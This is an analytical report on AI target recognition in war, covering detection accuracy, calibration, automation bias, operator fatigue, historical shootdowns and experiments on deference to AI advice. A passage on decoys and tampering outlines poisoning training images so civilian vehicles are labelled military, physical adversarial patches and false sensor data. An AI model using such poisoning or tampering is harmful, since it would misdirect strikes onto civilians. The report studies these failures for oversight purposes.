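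Detection scores that had fallen to between 10% and 30% began to recover after the Maven team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and suppliers retrained their algorithms on them. This took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war. To prepare in advance, the Pentagon started a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it has shown its most senior officer software that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of sea spray on the lens of a drone boat with only one camera can interrupt tracking. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson adds that target recognition on board the drones meant for a Pacific war had not been successful, partly because the software was difficult to fit to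 many manufacturers' aircraft.

Extra training for one setting can make a detector worse in another. Liezenga and colleagues retrained a detector on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities and suburbs. Its average precision on military images taken from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but on images taken from the ground it fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. An army that moves its software from one front to another therefore has to test it again, even in settings where it used to work well.

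Bad weather seems to cause missed detections more than false ones. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compares the same artificial scenes in clear and bad weather. The share of objects that detectors missed rose by 15.8 percentage points in snow and 12.7 in fog, but the share of detections that were false hardly changed. The objects were other drones, not people or vehicles on the ground. If the same is true of ground targets, snow would make software overlook more people, including civilians, without a burst of false alerts to warn the operator.

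A test can hide this weakness if its images are too similar to the training images, as in MSTAR, a widely used collection of military radar images. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists 3,112 training images taken at an angle of 17 degrees and 2,778 test images taken at 15 degrees. They cover 11 types of target, with one serial number for each type, so the T-72 tank in the test images is the same vehicle as in the training images, seen from almost the same angle. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the software would recognise a different T-72 with branches on the hull.

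### Decoys, camouflage and tampering

Camouflage can cause missed detections, and decoys can cause false identifications. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* lists decoys, snow and dense foliage among the things that hinder Maven. A detector can label a good inflatable tank "tank" because it has the shape the detector was trained to recognize. Exposing the decoy may take a different kind of evidence, such as infrared images showing that the engine never warms up.

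Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the US Congress to guarantee people a minimum time to decide before a weapon attacks, describes two subtler ways an enemy could fool the software. The enemy could tamper with training images so that the finished software consistently labels civilian vehicles as military ones. It could also make small changes to real objects. In one experiment, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made a recognition program confidently classify it as a speed limit sign. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add in *AI Decision Support Systems* that an enemy could feed false sensor data to a system in use.

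The evidence for these subtler attacks comes from experiments, and the attacks require access to the software or good knowledge of it. Decoys and camouflage nets require neither, and armies already use them. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people should stay involved because they can recognise attacks that algorithms cannot. This is true of tape on a stop sign, but people were building decoys to fool each other long before detection software existed.

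### Overconfident scores

The label "tank, 0.9" means a 90% chance that the object is a tank only if the software is well calibrated, so that about 90% of all detections with a score near 0.9 are correct. An operator will probably read it as a 90% chance either way.

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recognition program. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that the program was trained on images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested on images of several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but gave its confidence as 90%. Simpson was less worried by the low accuracy than by the program being "confidently wrong". Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* attributes the failure to too little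 of the right kind of data.

The test is five years old and software has improved a great deal since, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that steep views are still a weak point. It is harder to tell whether today's confidence scores are better calibrated, because the 2026 tests by Liezenga, Shuvo and Zhou all measure accuracy and not calibration.

Even a well-calibrated score can mislead when targets are rarer than in the test images. If software is calibrated on images in which half the vehicles are targets, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that a vehicle is a target, so the evidence in the image has multiplied the even starting odds by nine. On a road where 10 of 10,000 vehicles are targets, the starting odds are 1 to 999. The same evidence raises them to 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%, but the screen still shows 0.9. Engineers can correct the score if they know the base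 rate, but in a war they can usually only guess it.

Calibration alone is also not enough. Software that gave every vehicle on that road a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling targets from other vehicles.

### What software does better than people

A detector gives the same image the same score at 4 a.m. as at noon. Its threshold stays the same through an uneventful night, while a human observer's tends to rise, and it processes the edges of the frame as thoroughly as the centre. This consistency helps prevent the errors that tired or bored operators make on long watches. Software can also search far more ground than people can and pass what it finds to them for checking, which the Maven team considered the ideal use.

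The analysts in Somalia returned to Maven after a specialist worked alongside them and adjusted how they used it. One turning point came during a tense live operation, when an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted. The story shows that software can find people whom operators miss, but it doesn't report how often this happens or how many false alerts the analysts had to check.

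Even with a fixed threshold, the software's performance varies with the quality of the images. At dusk or in fog, real targets get lower scores, so more of them fall below the threshold. Software's errors are also less varied than people's. Two analysts may disagree about a shape on a roof, which may prompt a closer look, whereas a hundred drones running the same detector will tend to make the same mistake.

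### From recognising an object to judging a target

All these tests concern what an object is, but whether anyone may lawfully attack it depends on other facts, which the image may not contain. Under the laws of war, a civilian is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and a fighter who has surrendered may not be attacked. A tank is nearly always a military object, so recognising one answers most of the legal question. But a pickup truck may belong to anyone, and a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a shepherd.

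Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that an operator would still have to judge the threat posed by anything their detectors found. This is partly because they had merged all vehicles into one class. Finer classes would distinguish tanks from cars, but not farmers from people laying bombs.

Suppose a village has 1,000 men, of whom 10 are fighters. All 10 carry rifles, and so do 190 civilians. A detector that identified rifles perfectly would flag all 200 armed men, but only 5% of them would be fighters. Precision was about the same in the vehicle example, where a better detector would have helped, but this detector already makes no errors in identifying rifles. Likewise, if a farmer clearing a ditch and a man burying a bomb look the same on video, neither a person nor a program can tell them apart from the video alone.

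More evidence could tell them apart, such as an earlier recording of what the man took out of his car, or an intercepted call. Models that combine images and language can in principle consider a written report along with the picture. Zhou and colleagues' test contains no people, behaviour or video, so it doesn't show that these models do this well. Airwars warns that risk-scoring programs like the one in its story often classify civilians as combatants, though it gives no error rate.

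A developer could also train a detector to output "fighter" directly. Someone would have to label the training images, but most people filmed by drones are never identified, so the labels would record what analysts believed at the time. The Predator crew in Uruzgan would have labelled men praying at dawn as Taliban, and software trained on such labels would repeat the error even when its operators were well rested.

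## How operators perform with target recognition software

Once software draws boxes round people and vehicles, the operator's job changes from searching the whole picture for anything that deserves attention to checking whether each box is labelled correctly. The operator still has to watch the rest of the frame, because the software may have missed something. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating the routine part of a job leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and erodes the skill they need for it.

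### Why reliable software is hard to check

Complacency means checking software less than its error rate warrants. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. People give less attention to a task that software seems to be handling, especially when they are busy with something else and the software is usually right. On this account, complacency should be worst when the operator is overloaded and the software is very reliable.

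Good software is also hard to check because its mistakes are rare, and people tend to miss rare targets. Suppose a checker can tell right recommendations from wrong ones with a d′ of 2 and uses the earlier formula for rare targets to set the criterion that gives the most correct answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations.

| Software is right | Wrong recommendations | Share of these the checker catches | Wrong ones that pass | Right ones the checker overturns |
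|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 400 | 79% | 85 | 69 |
| 86.7% of the time | 133 | 52% | 63 | 23 |
| 99% of the time | 10 | 10% | 9 | fewer than 1 |

Better software still reduces total errors, but the checker contributes less as the software improves. When the software is 99% accurate, nine of the ten wrong recommendations get through, even though the checker is neither tired nor lazy. A checker who gave more weight to avoiding wrongful strikes would object more readily and catch more of the wrong recommendations.

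### False alarms and missed targets

False alarms and misses affect operators differently. Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alert, and "reliance" to mean assuming that nothing is there when the software gives no alert. An operator who has dismissed 50 alerts that marked only rocks may ignore the next one, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. If the software tends to miss people instead, the operator can trust its alerts but has to keep searching the unmarked parts of the picture. In experiments, false alarms have reduced reliance as well as compliance, although in principle they should reduce only compliance.

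*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes a flight simulation that compared an aid prone to false alarms with one prone to misses. Both aids were right 60% of the time. People did much worse with the aid prone to false alarms than with no aid. The effects of the aid prone to misses were smaller, inconsistent and not statistically significant. But the first aid raised a false alarm in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong, a rate high enough to annoy any user.

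A milder bias towards false alarms may be worthwhile. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that an aid with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, while aids prone to misses appeared to hurt performance. It also matters which targets an aid gets wrong. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on the hard ones. An operator could likewise lose trust in a program that labels a cow "person", even if it is good at finding people under trees.

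Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested the effect of changing only the threshold of target recognition software. They had 70 people at a Canadian university look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The software was right 83% of the time, with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, at both settings. At one setting it raised false alarms in 12% of the empty images and missed 22% of the mines, and at the other it raised false alarms in 24% and missed 10%.

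When the software reported mines more readily, participants who did not know about the change did too. Those who knew the software's false-alarm rate kept their own threshold steadier and trusted the software more. A commander who lowers the software's threshold without telling the crew might therefore make them more likely to identify people as fighters.

The software did not make participants more accurate overall. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time without it, and 81% or 82% with it. At the setting with more false alarms, their sensitivity was significantly lower than in the second of the two rounds without software.

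### The 70% estimate

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how accurate an aid has to be to help its user. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no clear difference. A few comparisons from studies that had tested several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to these scores against the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all events that it classified correctly. The line crossed zero at 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and an aid less reliable than that was more likely to do harm than good.

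The estimate applies only to operators who can see the raw data, rather than just a label, and who know or have learned from experience that the software makes mistakes.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They used the size of each effect, because statistical significance depends heavily on how many people took part. Their measure was Cohen's d, the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations, and the fitted line was

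d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This line crosses zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both came from the same research group. Without those two, the data would contain no threshold. Both studies used flight simulations, one of them with drones, and measured the harm on participants' secondary tasks. In an artificial search task, by contrast, an aid that was right only 67% of the time helped a great deal.

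Reliability is also a poor measure when targets are rare. On the road with 10 targets among 10,000 vehicles, a program that never raised an alert would be 99.9% reliable. Rein and colleagues found that software that warns air traffic controllers of collisions passed or failed the 65% test depending on how many uneventful pairs of aircraft they counted. Maven reportedly recognised 60% of tanks in Ukraine, but that figure is a hit rate rather than a measure of reliability, so it does not show that Maven falls below the threshold.

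How accurate an aid must be to help should depend on how accurate the person is without it. Advice that is right 75% of the time could help someone who is right 60% of the time, but would do little for someone who is right 95% of the time. Advice that is no better than a coin toss can only waste time. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had students sort shapes into circles and ellipses, and found that advice that was right 50% of the time made them slower than having none. Advice that was right 82% of the time did not make them faster, though it helped with the harder shapes.

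Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 participants for following most of the wrong advice that the more reliable aid gave on hard shapes. The researchers took this as a sign that the four were not engaged, but an army would want to know about people who follow wrong advice this often.

The 70% figure suggests that a poor aid can do harm, but it is too uncertain and too dependent on the task to use as a minimum standard for target recognition software.

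### Two hours of authorising strikes

The two-hour drone simulation by Wohleber et al. (2019) comes closest to combining a long watch with software of different quality. Each of 131 psychology students supervised four simulated drones. In the strike task, a photograph showed two to seven tanks, some friendly and some hostile. The two kinds differed slightly in their proportions and barrel length. Software drew red boxes round the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise the strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or overrule the recommendation. In an easier task, students counted green diamonds on a map while the software suggested a number.

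Each task came up 60 times. The advice was right 60% of the time for 64 of the students and 86.7% of the time for the other 67. Wohleber et al. chose these rates so that one was below the 70% estimate and the other above it. The students also had other small jobs, but the researchers kept the pace slow to bore them.

Better advice from the software raised accuracy in both tasks. In the strike task, students with the poor advice performed steadily for about 45 minutes, then got worse for an hour. Their performance was lowest between 90 and 105 minutes, when the drop from the first 15 minutes had an effect size of almost 2 (0.8 counts as large). With the better advice, the largest drop was about half that size. Students also let more images expire unexamined after the first 45 minutes, whichever advice they had.

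In the last 15 minutes, accuracy returned to its starting level. The students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so they probably made a final effort. Because they recovered without a rest, they had not lost the ability to tell the tanks apart. Wohleber et al. suspect that the students' mental resources had run low and that extra motivation made up for it, but the recovery fits boredom at least as well.

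In the strike task, students agreed with the software less often as the two hours went on, and agreement fell most among those with the poor advice. Wohleber et al. had expected it to rise, because tired people tend to save effort, and tired drivers in simulators are readier to switch on automation. Relative to the software's accuracy, students agreed too often at the start and too rarely by the end. Wohleber et al. suggest that students stopped weighing the advice because it had become one more chore, even though this made their results worse.

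Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, however. Two judges who ignore each other still agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If the software is right with probability *r*, and a student deciding alone is right with probability *a*, they agree with probability

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Students probably did stop using the software's advice, although some of the measured fall in agreement could have come from their getting worse at recognizing tanks. If a student always ignored the advice and their own accuracy dropped from 90% to 70%, their agreement with the better software would fall from 79% to 65%, while their agreement with the poor software would fall only from 58% to 54%. Worse recognition alone would therefore make agreement fall most with the better software, but it fell most with the poor software.

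The experiment had no group that worked without advice, so it cannot show that either version was better than no advice. The participants were untrained students, and they were tired from time on the task rather than from lost sleep.

An earlier version of the simulation, which Wohleber et al. also describe, gave people too much to do, and they became less accurate and used the advice less. This fits poorly with the idea that overload makes people complacent. Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, used the same simulator to vary the workload and how much the software did. A heavier workload caused more distress. The level of automation changed how much people relied on the software, but not how hard they felt they were working.

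### Checking software after a night without sleep

The closest later experiments varied either fatigue or the quality of the software, but not both. Smith and colleagues tested fatigue on 36 trained military operators whose work includes searching sonar images of the seabed for threats. The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and did a simulated search at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without software in one of the two daytime sessions. In the other three, software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle.

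| | Daytime, no software | Daytime, with software | After midnight, with software | Next morning, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong circles accepted | – | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right circles rejected | – | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | – | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The software did not improve the operators' performance when they were rested. As the night went on, they showed no sign of accepting its mistakes without question. Their trust in the software fell although its behaviour had not changed, and by morning they were more confident in their own false alarms than they had been the day before. An operator's stated confidence may therefore be less reliable after a night awake, which matters when a commander acts on it.

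Smith and colleagues do not credit the software with keeping performance steady. The operators never worked without it while tired, and in an earlier experiment by the same group, similar operators performed just as well through the night without it. Experience and practice are more likely explanations. The operators took 103 minutes to finish the work with the software in the daytime, but 73 minutes by the last session. The results also rest on only five main targets per session, and the software's accuracy is secret.

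Tiredness might still slow an operator who has to take over when the software stops working. However, an earlier study found that people took over from highly automated systems faster as they grew more tired, though only if they were not very tired compared with others. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports an attempt to repeat this finding, in which fatigue made no difference but people who were more engaged in the task responded faster.

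A drop in the software's quality seems to do more damage. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants answered first on their own and again after seeing AI advice. When the advice got worse partway through, the share of good final choices fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials, then recovered to 33% in the five after that. Their first answers hardly changed, so their own judgement was intact but they were letting bad advice override it. Something similar could happen to a drone crew if snow or a shift in the front line makes the software's accuracy collapse without warning.

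These experiments give little support to the fear that a tired operator will approve whatever the software proposes. They suggest that crews can rely on software too much or too little, and that they may be slow to notice when its performance declines. None of the experiments tested a real crew on a real night shift with software that was nearly always right, the conditions in which complacency should be strongest.

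### What a second check is worth

Suppose software wrongly labels 100 civilians as fighters, and an operator reviews each alert. The figures are invented.

- A careful operator who catches 80% of the mistakes lets 20 through.
- A tired operator who examines every alert but catches only 60% lets 40 through.
- An operator who waves through half of the alerts unexamined, and checks the rest carefully, lets 60 through: all 50 of the unexamined ones and 10 of the others.

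In this example, not looking is worse than looking while tired. It can also cancel out an improvement in the software. If a new version makes only 50 such mistakes, but the operator trusts it enough to approve half of them without looking, 30 civilians pass the check, compared with 20 with the old version and a careful operator. For comparison, Smith's operators accepted 27 of every 100 wrong circles in the daytime and 23 the next morning.

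The next difficulty is that the operator and the software usually look at the same picture. Say 1,000 civilians pass under a drone, 900 in clear images and 100 in poor ones. The software and the operator each take 1% of the people in clear images for fighters, and half of those in poor images. Each of them therefore misidentifies 59 people. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.059 × 0.059 of the civilians, or between three and four people. But the same images fool both. In the poor ones alone, both are wrong about a quarter of the people, which makes 25. Two checks that look as if they let 3 or 4 mistakes through really let through about seven times as many. In general,

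P(both wrong) = P(software wrong) × P(operator wrong) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two tend to be wrong about the same people. Here it is about 0.022, much larger than the product of the two error rates.

In the calculation, the operator and the software judge each image separately, and only image quality links their errors. The gap would be even wider if the operator saw the software's label before deciding, because a box marked "fighter" can influence how a person reads a blurred shape. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call over-reliance on software a recognised cause of bad outcomes.

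The same dependence can arise when the operator and the software both fail to notice something. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes AI models that, when given a narrow task, leave out dangers they could otherwise report. A model told to look for trucks might not mention a child, and an operator who trusts the model might not look for one. The paper argues that the two lapses compound. This is plausible, but the paper combines a finding about models with older findings about people and does not test models and people together.

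Shared images are only part of the problem, because people also underuse good advice. If a person and a program are each right 84% of the time and err independently, they could be right about 90% of the time together, provided the person gives the program's yes or no its proper weight. Knocton's participants and their software were each about that accurate alone, but only 81% or 82% accurate together. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people did poorly even with an aid whose d′ was 3, and combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. This seemed to be mainly because they disregarded the aid too often.

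*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* cites five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. An algorithm that was right more than 90.5% of the time improved their performance, but they never did as well as the algorithm alone. They overturned some of its right answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. This supports letting software decide, at least where it is clearly better than the person at the whole task. But two photographs usually contain enough information to tell whether the faces match, while a video of a man digging may not show whether he is a farmer.

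Software can also help analysts without classifying the target. In *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search*, Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017) built an aid for people searching simulated aerial images for a person and judging whether that person held a weapon. It tracked the searcher's eyes and estimated how much of the available information they had taken in, then advised them to move on or to keep looking at the parts they had neglected. People using it worked about 1.5 times as efficiently with no loss of accuracy. Such an aid could stop a tired analyst from leaving an image too early, and because it never labels anyone a fighter, it cannot mislead the analyst with a wrong label.

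## Whether operators follow or reject software advice

Operators can rely on targeting software too much, which is called automation bias, or reject advice that is at least as good as their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. Critics of military AI mostly warn of automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars have repeated this warning so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although hardly anyone has tested it on military decisions. Official reports show that two often-cited cases in which US forces shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, one in 1988 and the other in 2003, are not simple examples of people trusting or distrusting a machine.

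### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it.

In a letter approving the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data but was never advertised as able to identify a type of aircraft. The official inquiry therefore does not support the claim that the crew rejected a correct recommendation. Aegis gave them none, and they had to work out what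 the plane was from its course, height, speed and radio signals.

Their first mistake concerned a transponder, a radio that answers a query with a code. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used, an operator received a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment picked up replies only from an area he had to select by hand, and he had left it pointing at the airfield. The code probably came from a fighter on the ground and did not appear again after the first few minutes, but most of the crew now believed they were tracking an F-14.

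The airliner was climbing, but shortly before the captain fired, a crew member began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. His own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed the report on without checking his own display. He said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. The captain was also fighting Iranian speedboats and had less than a minute to make the final decision.

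General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false reports of a descent came from fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which the mind rejects data that do not fit what it expects. Scenario fulfillment resembles the confirmation bias of the Predator crew in Uruzgan. Crist's explanation is a rare official mention of fatigue. The investigators had asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to look into the crew's perceptions, but the two arrived after the hearings, so they could not measure how tired anyone had been during the engagement.

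*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, gives a different explanation. In this account, the computers had changed the airliner's track number and given its old number to an American jet that was descending. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the American jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also considers such a mix-up as a possible cause. If it happened, a confusing design misled people who were trying to use the system's data. Crowe recommended that the large displays clearly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

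A better example of misplaced faith in technology comes from a nearby frigate, USS Sides. Its commander saw that the plane was climbing and giving off no signals typical of a fighter, and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the Patriot system classified the aircraft as attacking missiles. Automation bias is a plausible explanation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators learned in training to trust its software.

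That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile. The board estimated that the batteries may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million such opportunities, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two shootdowns. When real targets are this rare, even very accurate software can be too unreliable to trust automatically.

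Trust in the software was only part of the problem. The transponder system for telling friend from foe worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The batteries were also poorly linked to other radars that might have corrected the mistake. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, Central Command found that the Tornado's transponder was faulty and that the Patriot crew fired in perceived self-defence, following existing procedures and rules. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, blamed the rules. He asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when almost everything in the sky was American or British.

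A crew that follows its training and procedures is not necessarily biased. The people who wrote the procedures had placed too much trust in the system, and a psychological test of the operators might not have revealed this. The board says there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong. It recommended giving operators more control.

### A second opinion on an aircraft

Experiments can separate good advice from bad more clearly than accident reports can. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

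Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had to identify ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then got a second opinion and could change their answer. The opinion came from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

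People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that complete novices are wary of AI, people who know a little are overconfident about it, and people who know more have a better sense of its limits.

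The curve is a weak basis for predicting what a trained operator will do. Few participants were near its upper end, as three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1. Some of the advice was right, so switching less often does not necessarily show better judgement. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, which suggests that many had little skill of their own with which to judge the advice.

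In 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
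| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice, and its figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public by either measure, but the risk of following any one piece of wrong advice was about twice as high as the 3.9% and 9.0%.

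These figures also leave out people who had made the same mistake as the software before they saw its advice. The advice would have confirmed their error without changing their answer. This would be just as dangerous in a real strike, and operators and software are likely to make the same errors when both rely on the same poor image.

The finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials is harder to interpret. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, or about 258, then 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The total of 516 supports this explanation, because it is close to the number of easy rounds in which 236 cadets would have received AI advice of any kind.

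If the cadets were right 77% of the time before seeing the advice, as they were in the practice rounds, they initially disagreed with correct advice in only about 59 trials. They accepted it in the 29 of those that were not counted as rejections, or about half. This is a rough estimate, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the cadets' distrust of the software from confidence in their own first answers.

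The researchers suggest that the cadets followed wrong advice less often because of their training, but did not test this. The cadets were also much better at the task, and the model adjusts for skill using only five practice rounds. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or software made no significant difference. This suggests good judgement about advice, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

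### Random advice on whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and they could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed at random in half the trials, and nobody told participants whether they or the robot had been right.

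| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. Even so, the robot's random advice removed most or all of the participants' advantage over guessing.

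Whether participants were foolish to give way depends on what they believed about the robot. Let *a* be the participant's accuracy and *r* the robot's, and suppose that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the participant was right is

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r]

A participant who is right 72% of the time and disagrees with a robot that is right 90% of the time has only a 22% chance of being right, so it makes sense to switch. If the robot is guessing, the chance stays at 72% and switching is a mistake. The online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. It was reasonable to defer to a robot they believed was better than they were, but the belief was wrong and they had no feedback to correct it. Drone crews are in a similar position if they seldom learn whether the people they identified as fighters really were.

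### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest military study, found the opposite tendency. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but describes this as a single study with clear limitations.

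In signal detection terms, participants set a stricter criterion for the software's targets than for those from intelligence officers. This would spare some civilians whom the software had misidentified, but it would also let some fighters go. The stricter criterion does not show that participants could tell the software's good recommendations from its bad ones. They might trust the software less than they trust an officer but still more than its accuracy warrants.

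The result is hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. A reader of *AI for Military Support* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about the study, suggested that participants may have behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny. People may also be more careful with a few test cases than with a queue of real ones.

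### Why the results differ

Whether people followed the advice depended partly on whether they could check it. The cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, and they seldom followed wrong advice. Holbrook's participants, by contrast, had only a fading memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Those who gave way to the robot in the laboratory had initially been 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who kept their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people switched more often in the harder rounds, but only by three or four percentage points.

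When people can see the answer for themselves, they may ignore software altogether. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes Australian experiments from 2024 in which people in simulated battles decided whether to shoot. Writing about realistic simulations of this kind, the Australian Army Research Centre warns against assuming that people will give a system's data any weight. A drone operator can usually check from the video whether a box marked "truck" contains a truck, but may be unable to check a claim that the driver is a fighter.

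High stakes seem to make people more cautious about killing, whatever the software recommends. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to accept the system's targets when many civilians might die. Holbrook's participants changed their minds less readily after identifying an image as civilian than after identifying it as enemy, so the robot's advice was less likely to lead them into a strike than out of one. But they switched often overall, which shows that people can still follow bad advice when the consequences are serious, at least when those consequences are imaginary.

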